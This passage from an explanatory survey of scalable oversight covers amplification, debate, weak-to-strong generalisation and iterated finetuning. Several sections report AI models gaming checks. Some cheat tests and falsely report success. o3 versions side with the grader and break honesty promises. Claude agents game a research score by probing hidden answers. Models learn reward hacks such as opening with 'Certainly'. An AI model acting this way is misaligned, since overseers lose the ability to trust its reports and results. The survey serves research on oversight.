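where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who makes up questions in many different ways would come up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a one-in-a-million question has a complexity of about 20. Some questions are too simple to divide further. If all of these are safe, and every other question splits into simpler ones, then a question just complex enough to carry an attack reaches the copies only in pieces too simple to carry one. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one person, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

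Christiano counts a subquestion as simpler than the original question if many other questions also lead to it. For example, "When did it happen?" is simpler than a question about whether some event helped to cause the Great Depression. Splitting a question does not always produce simpler subquestions in this sense. If every question has 16 subquestions, his condition requires that anyone who sees a subquestion has at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. He was sure that researchers would find a better definition.

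He also thought that people could test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds could try about two million a year. He thought that with some deliberate searching for attacks, this could be as effective as testing 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that that many questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Such a search would find inputs that make a person behave strangely, but it would probably miss questions that the person answers calmly and wrongly if the testers believe the same wrong answer.

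### What the restriction costs

Some knowledge works only on whole inputs. Wei Dai gave the example of a French translator who can translate a sentence but can't explain how. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Ought's judges had a similar difficulty when short quotations left out context they needed.

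Christiano accepted this loss. He described the result as an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. He hoped enough copies could still become very capable by learning from outside sources, including human experts, although relying on them brings back some of the risk. Wei Dai asked whether such an overseer could ever learn to understand its users and notice when their instructions were ambiguous. Christiano agreed it could not do this reliably at first, but hoped it would improve with amplification.

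Meta-execution also leaves some shared errors. People answer certain simple questions by intuition and can't say where the answer came from. If the intuition is wrong, every copy of the person makes the same mistake, and the question can't be divided into smaller ones. Christiano suggested approaching such a question from different directions, but this helps only if those approaches lead to different intuitive answers.

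Meta-execution also does not remove the danger that well-meaning members do harm together, which Christiano had conceded to Yudkowsky. One copy might ask what the user wants and another which action would best satisfy that description. Each question is reasonable, but together they can lead the group to pursue a crude description of the user's wishes regardless of the consequences. A commenter added that the system as a whole remains vulnerable to attack even if its members are safe. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

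In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving accepted that people make systematic errors and looked for arguments that hold despite them. Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. In a debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument holds despite errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

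The difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters who train to win may learn to ask mostly about that 1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know how often people get those questions wrong. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that the questions bearing on any one dispute are such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob might be able to replace every answer Alice needs.

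### Training for approval

Even without a debate, training can concentrate a model's mistakes in people's blind spots. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 20% of its work, and reviewers would notice nine in ten of them. If training for the reviewers' approval removes 90% of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others, the model's error rate falls to 3.8%. But reviewers now miss more than half of the remaining mistakes, up from a tenth. Adding reviewers with the same blind spots would not catch the missed mistakes.

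Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examined how this could affect AI safety research. They considered a plan in which AI agents do more and more of that research. Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. As in amplification, each new model becomes part of the overseer for the next. The plan assumes that the first agent is not scheming and that each agent can help assess a slightly more capable one.

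Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that even well-intentioned agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because the work includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. People are good at deciding whether a picture shows a bus, though that has no precise standard either, but it is much harder to decide what an experiment on one model implies about a more advanced one. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they must rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests.

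People have misjudged such evidence before. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and physicists gave it up only after experiments and a new theory. Researchers may not be able to correct an overconfident safety assessment in time, because they may discover the mistake only after deploying the system.

Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

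- Training for human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors.
- Agents can produce more research than people can review carefully, with more hidden connections between studies.
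- Some arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but no experiment has yet measured its size. Current models do cut corners on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

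### Ten studies that may count as one

The problem of studies that share an assumption gets worse as their number grows. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. For illustration, suppose researchers start with a 10% probability of scheming and each result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the ten results are independent, the probability falls to about 0.01%. If they depend so heavily on the shared theory that together they provide only as much evidence as one result, it falls to about 5%.

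Some shared assumptions are easy to see, such as the use of the same technique in two papers, but checking papers in pairs may not reveal others. For example, two tosses of a fair coin give three facts: whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

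Researchers could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would be easier to combine. But if an agent chooses the papers, the researchers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Debate and amplification offer little help, because they usually combine answers by simpler rules, such as accepting a claim if all its parts are true.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments. In one, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and researchers would score the studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. In another, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers to find out which kinds reviewers miss.

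### Models that side with their grader

A model that makes honest mistakes finds its overseer's blind spots by accident, but one that works out what its grader will reward can find them much more efficiently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training produces such models, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

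The researchers changed what these models believed by training them on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the job.

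An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. In both cases, OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version mostly did what the grader rewarded.

The researchers had to give the grader and the leaders opposite preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. They also tested harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less. A version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b,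 that was trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the experiments covered only coding tasks, but the results are still a reason to worry about amplified feedback. A model whose goal is to please the overseer behaves just like one whose goal is to do the task well as long as the overseer is right, so training favors neither. When the overseer is wrong, the two behave differently, and training rewards the one that pleases the overseer.

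### Flaws that nobody can find

An overseer may also miss a mistake hidden in a very large argument. In one form of debate, a debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a human judge can assess the claim that is left. The judge checks only one path through the argument, so this works only if the opponent can find the path that leads to the flaw.

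In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this method with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found ways to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous. They found no remedy for "obfuscated arguments," in which many steps lead to a false conclusion and neither debater knows which few steps are wrong.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could find the factor. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range, and each time the opponent can only guess which part contains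 the factor.

If someone splits the search for a number's factors into a million ranges and asks a different copy about each, every copy can honestly reply that its range almost certainly contains no factor. Someone who treats each "almost certainly" as certain will conclude that the number is prime, even if it is not. Voting does not help, because a second or third opinion on any range would agree with the first.

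Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to recognise this trick, but the physics arguments were harder. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten such claims will be false, but the debater won't know which. Honest arguments were also long and needed nearly every step to be right. Some had about 30 steps before the debaters had laid out half the argument, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

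Checking more steps helps only to a point. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and must check 950 to have a 95% chance. Judges also make mistakes. One who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would accept 950 sound steps in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off and gives conditions under which a series of small checks is still more reliable than one large one. In its simulations, which used AI models in place of people, answers that were not revised under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

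Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They suspected that no such argument exists for many important decisions, and that this limits amplification as well as debate.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until a person judges the last part. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more the larger the error is.

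If Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same again, it is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that limits her average gains without needing too much more computation than hers. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts per claim. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice must divide each claim into only a few parts. The proof's method for finding Bob's reply requires the correct answers, so developers cannot use it and would have to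 hope that training finds such a reply.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can also answer every part correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are in favour, one error is enough and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100.

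If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice can lose even though she is right. The method is still safe because it doesn't reward false claims, but it can't confirm the true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical steps, which are often unstable, and debate for the rest. Barnes doubted that the method solves her original examples. She saw the difficulty as accepting honest arguments while rejecting every suspicious one, and had never thought rejection alone was impossible.

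A majority-vote construction like von Neumann's can make an argument stable if the argument has enough independent evidence. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get that wrong. The guarantees also assume that Alice and Bob have similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could know about flaws that Bob can't anticipate. A version from July 2026 corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

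### A stronger guarantee and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or picks a part of it to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when most do not. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, there is at least a one-in-four chance that she is wrong about it.

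With d levels of division, Bob needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts to catch a lie. For three levels and a ρ of 4, ρᵈ is 64. If every claim has 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's answers and not how they reached them. Unstable arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers can use some knowledge of how people's judgements fit together.

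These results are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left experiments with language models to later work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related method with one AI system instead of two debaters. The judge can return the system to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else. The task was to recognise a digit by majority vote over many partial views of an image. A few wrong views rarely change such a vote, so the experiment can measure how much checking the method saves, but not how often real arguments are stable.

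### What unlimited computation would change

Irving describes amplification and debate as shortcuts through an enormous computation in which people would judge every branch of every argument. Whether the full computation would be safe despite people's mistakes is a separate question from whether the shortcuts lead to the same result.

Obfuscated arguments are a problem only for the shortcut. With unlimited computation, a debater could find the factor of RSA-2048, or the group could check every step of the argument. Either would expose the flaw, as long as people judged the individual steps correctly. The original theorems about debate assumed debaters with unlimited computation.

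Inputs on which people always fail could cause even the full computation to fail. Dividing a question removes some of these errors, and the group may find another way to the answer that avoids the mistaken judgement. But if every copy is wrong about a question too simple to divide, and the final answer depends on it, adding more copies or time will not correct the error.

These same errors are what make training for approval harmful, since a model can't exploit an overseer who has no blind spots. If the overseer does have blind spots, more computation makes the problem worse. If one candidate answer in a million would fool the overseer into giving it the top score, a model that produces a single answer will almost never produce one of these, but a search through ten million independent candidates has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one.

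## What a trained model inherits from its supervisor

Perfect distillation would reproduce all of the amplified system's mistakes in the trained model, or student. Real training copies the system less exactly, which can be an advantage because the student tends to lose mistakes that follow no pattern, though it tends to keep those that do.

### Noise that cancels and mistakes that don't

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from labels that were mostly wrong. Each picture appeared once with its correct label and 100 times with a randomly chosen one, so a picture of a 7 was labelled 7 about 11 times and each other digit about 10 times. One network still recognised 91% of new pictures. Because the wrong labels were spread about evenly across the other nine digits, their effects largely cancelled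 out, and the network learned from the small surplus of correct labels.

A network needs more correct labels when its training data is noisier. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000. It could still learn when the wrong labels favoured a particular digit, as long as the correct digit stayed slightly more common.

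People's mistakes often depend on the details of a picture, unlike the wrong labels in this experiment. Suppose a labeller reads every 7 with a crossbar as a 1. All the crossed 7s then have the same wrong label, so the errors don't cancel out. A network that predicts the labels well has to learn the mistake, and more data from the same labeller will reinforce it.

Reinforcement learning shows a similar contrast. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. If a checker errs at random, correct answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

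J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference of 0.5 still favours correct answers, so the model should learn the right thing at about half speed. When J is zero there is nothing to learn from, and when it is negative the model learns to be wrong.

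The survey describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left J at 0.2. One model trained with these rewards still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers with consistent faults. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give this second model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6%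 under an accurate checker. Accuracy can collapse like this even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because training makes the rewarded behaviour more common.

Consistent wrong rejections did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. That worked because other formats were available. An overseer who rejects correct answers because she can't follow them leaves the model no such alternative, and she is most likely to do this on hard questions. One checker in the survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

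### How much of the gap a student closes

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to measure whether a student outgrows its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

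PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, 1 if the weak labels work as well as correct ones, and negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. In one test, AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, identified 56.6% of pictures correctly. A stronger vision model, DINO, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. The PGR was therefore 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. A weaker version of DINO reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, for a PGR of 0.58. The weaker version closed a larger share of its gap but still identified fewer pictures correctly.

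Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues called weak-to-strong generalisation. They argued that a strong model has already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.5, meaning they closed more than half the gap between their supervisor and the same strong model trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 where student and supervisor differed most in size.

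Results were much worse on reward modeling, the closest of these tasks to oversight, where the student predicts which of two answers people prefer. The PGR was usually about 0.1. The "correct" labels were also people's preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would have meant only that the student predicted those preferences as well as possible.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. To find out which errors a student copies, Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The student did far better than its labels when the errors were random, but improved very little when it could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly.

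*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically that a simple (linear) student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. For example, if a valuer overprices houses with red doors, a student that sees only floor area can't learn this prejudice as long as door colour is unrelated to area, but a student that also sees the doors will learn it. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A more accurate supervisor therefore doesn't always produce a more accurate student.

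Comparing several supervisors with one another isn't enough to decide which one to learn from. Li and Cai prove that the supervisors' disagreements give no information about an error they all share, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They construct two situations that call for opposite choices of supervisor but look identical without known correct answers. Sometimes only a few such answers are needed to tell the situations apart.

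### Nine Claude agents and a score of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on AI agents that searched for better training methods. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers was preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings through a forum, then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

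The successful methods mostly used the strong model itself to decide which weak labels to trust. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, used a signal inside the strong model that stayed consistent when the order of the two answers was swapped. It gave very little weight to examples where this signal disagreed with the weak label.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on tasks not used to develop them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned methods scored about half as much. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, one of the leading methods gained half a percentage point, which was within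 the noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, because they had tried only one simple way of asking for them.

Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. In coding, agents were supposed to predict whether a program was correct, but they ran the programs to find out. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the hidden answer from whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of this. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably partly due to tuning against the test. The scores in mathematics and coding are better evidence that the best method works.

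### When the weak supervisor is a person

In these experiments the small model stands in for people, but it makes different mistakes. A small model often errs because it can't do the task. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of these errors, but warned that this might not hold with human supervisors. Large models have had little practice at imitating small ones, but they learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting human mistakes.

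"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case by adding the weak model's verdict to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 even with the added confidence term. A student may therefore learn to copy its supervisor when the supervisor's answers are easy to predict.

The agents' methods have a related weakness. They give the most weight to labels that the strong model agrees with, which makes sense if the two models err for different reasons. But a model trained on human writing may have learned the same misconception its human supervisor holds. The two would then agree on the wrong answer, and the method would give that example extra weight.

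Other ways of filtering out a supervisor's errors also depend on knowing something about those errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a system that uses a weak teacher's internal activity and a small set of correct answers to learn when to believe the teacher. No comparable readout exists for a human teacher. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes describing the evaluator, including its flaws, to the student during training, and then describing an ideal evaluator when the student is in use. This could help with a known flaw, such as a liking for flattery, but developers can't describe a blind spot they share with the evaluator.

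A second reason for caution is that the strong models' training text probably included many of the tasks, or similar ones, done by competent people. This can't fully explain the results, because DINO was pretrained without labelled pictures and still outperformed AlexNet. But Burns and colleagues point out that abilities beyond any human's would not appear in text written by people and may be harder to draw out. They suggested testing the comparison with people directly, for example by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest current models. Until someone runs that test, a PGR of 0.97 is good evidence that a student can overcome a small model's incompetence, but weak evidence that it can overcome a person's consistent errors.

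### Imitations of imitations

PGR measures how well a student does a task. In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked whether a copy of a good person would still be good, which is harder to score. An exact imitation would be, because it would have all the person's properties and no others. He found this the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme because it avoids the usual dangers of training a system to win approval. But he doubted that exact imitation was feasible. He argued that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be harder to build a Go program that a scholar could mistake for the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one that could beat him. A model that could imitate a person perfectly would already be dangerously powerful.

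He therefore wanted to know how quickly the guarantee weakens as the imitation gets less exact. He thought this depended on how the copy differs from the original. If a model behaved exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower, he would still largely trust it. But if all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell the model from a human, nothing would protect against harmful behaviour that people can't detect. Amplification makes the question harder because the next model imitates a group of imitations. The scheme would interest him as a practical proposal only if good character survived both kinds of copying, despite the flaws in each.

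Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected imperfect copies to make widespread mistakes, possibly so many that they would not be competent. He wanted to ensure that a copy could be much less intelligent than the original without becoming harmful. As with groups of workers, that meant preventing harmful searching. He hoped to do this by having a smarter overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, and by finding the situations in which the model was most likely to behave badly. He conceded that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

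On this reply, the kind of error matters more than the amount. More amplification might repair a copy that has forgotten some chemistry. A copy that has learned to please its supervisor is more dangerous, even though it may still have a high PGR.

### Traits that fade and traits that grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to a tendency, rather than a skill, when models learn from other models. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) The researchers gave a model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for people and a habit of giving reckless financial advice. That model produced training data for a successor, which produced data for the next, and so on. An AI judge scored each model for the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted the trait as growing if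 its score rose by at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later.

The study compared three ways of training a successor model. In the first, the successor learned to reproduce its predecessor's chat answers. In the second, it learned to reproduce its predecessor's free-form documents. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer version.

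| What the successor learned from | Where each cycle started | What usually happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Initial model | Faded or stayed level |
| Documents | Initial model | Faded or stayed level (grew in 12 of 270 runs) |
| Documents | Previous model | Did not grow |
| Preferences | Initial model | Faded or stayed level |
| Preferences | Previous model | Often grew, sometimes to an extreme |

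With chat answers, the amount of data largely determined whether a trait lasted. Given enough examples, a mystical, effusive tone stayed level for at least 20 cycles. Traits rarely grew stronger, and the growth was easily disrupted. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they reran several cases of growth with new random numbers, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the original model with the trait, but in only 1 of 170 that also recreated that model.

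Roe and colleagues explain the difference by how each method trains the successor. Imitation has a fixed target, the predecessor's behaviour, and the successor usually falls a little short of it. Preference training pushes the successor away from the rejected answers and towards the chosen ones, which can carry it past its predecessor. If each cycle adds 5 points to a trait, ten cycles that build on one another leave it 50 points higher, while ten that all restart from the initial model leave it only 5 points higher. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, because even a slight difference between generations gave the training a direction.

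When a trait grew, it usually damaged the model. After repeated training on chat answers, the superstitious model replied almost entirely in lucky emojis, which any user would notice. Preference training did less damage. Sentences became very short, but the answers stayed fairly coherent, so a model could become much more biased and still seem to work. The effusive tone grew a great deal, contempt for people grew moderately, and the reckless advice grew only slightly.

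These experiments were small, with twelve test questions per trait, and no human or amplified system corrected the models between cycles. They still bear on Yudkowsky's question, because imitation that weakens a bad tendency can also weaken a good one. A successor trained on too little data may therefore lose the care that its human supervisor showed. More data may preserve the tendency, but imitation alone does not strengthen it.

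The other way to distil the amplified system is to train a model for its approval, which is closer to preference training. If the person in that system slightly prefers agreeable answers, this training pushes every new model towards giving them. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, because restarting from the initial model mostly prevented such a bias from growing. Restarting removes the accumulated effect of earlier rounds, but the person's preference still shapes each new model.

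## Whether errors accumulate over repeated rounds

Mistakes can grow or fade over rounds of amplification and distillation, like the biases in the experiments by Roe and colleagues. The outcome depends on how much old error each round passes on and how much new error it adds.

### A model with two numbers

Let e be the share of wrong answers before a round and e′ the share afterwards. As an illustration, suppose that

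e′ = a·e + b,

where a is the share of the old error that the round passes on, and b is the new error that it adds. If the first model makes no mistakes and every round adds 1%, the error rate develops as follows:

| Share passed on (a) | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1% | 2.2% | 7.4% | 26% |

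When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), whatever its starting value. With a at 0.5 and b at 1%, a model that starts with 20% of its answers wrong ends up with close to 2% wrong. When a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing, and the formula stops making sense as the error nears 100%.

Removing old errors can matter more than avoiding new ones. If a is 0.9 and b is 1%, the error settles at 10%. Halving b cuts this to 5%, while lowering a to 0.5 instead cuts it to 2%.

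The share passed on, a, can exceed 1 because an amplified answer depends on several replies. With ten independent replies and no voting, a is close to 10 for small errors. Voting lowers a. In the earlier illustration of alternating amplification and voting, a rose with the error rate, and errors shrank if they began below about 3.5%. The value of a also depends on the kind of error, because a vote that removes most random errors leaves shared errors in place.

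### Go has a final score

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success of a loop like this. It started with random play and improved only by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Christiano presented AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for his own scheme in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (first published in October 2017). The program trains its neural network on the results of a slow search that takes 1,600 steps per move, and the network guides that search by suggesting moves and estimating who will win. A better network makes the search stronger, so the training target keeps improving as the network does. Christiano wanted to replace the search with a way of thinking longer. He hoped that if a policy started out close enough to having good intentions, longer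 thinking would improve both its intelligence and its intentions.

In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that AlphaGo Zero keeps improving because Go supplies an outside score. He imagined a different Go program, a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps. They then run the first network from that state for another 200 steps, and train again. If the first network can't keep improving however long it runs, the whole series can't either, and nothing in the loop will reveal this, because only the network itself evaluates how well it is playing.

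AlphaGo Zero also relies on its own estimates during a game, but every game ends with a winner. If the network overrates a position, it tends to lose from there, and training on the result lowers the estimate. In the two-number model, the results of games push *a* below 1.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that to be good enough. When a commenter on his post made a point similar to Yudkowsky's, he conceded that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the reason for running experiments.

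Another commenter asked whether amplification is also grounded, since the chain of consultation eventually reaches a person who answers without help. This ties the simplest answers to that person's judgement, so it can correct mistakes the model introduces but not mistakes the person makes.

The analogy is also limited because a loop's success in making a program stronger at Go is no evidence that the loop would preserve good intentions. As AlexMennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, people measure success at Go on a single axis and often see no distinction between capability and alignment.

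### The first trained test

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues left out the outside score. Besides the permutation task, the model had to

- work out the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables,
- add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern,
- find the distance between two points in a network, and
- find the label of the group that a point belongs to.

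Each question came with a large set of facts, such as all the links in the network, but the overseer could look up only individual facts.

Four training processes ran at the same time. The overseer answered some questions with the main model's help, and the researchers recorded each subquestion and final answer. A second model learned from these records to imitate the overseer. The imitator and copies of the main model answered many more questions together, and the main model learned to reproduce their answers.

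The imitator had to learn only how to divide questions and combine replies, which took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer per task. Learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, but about half as much computation per question. If the same holds for people, a loop like this would need relatively little of their time.

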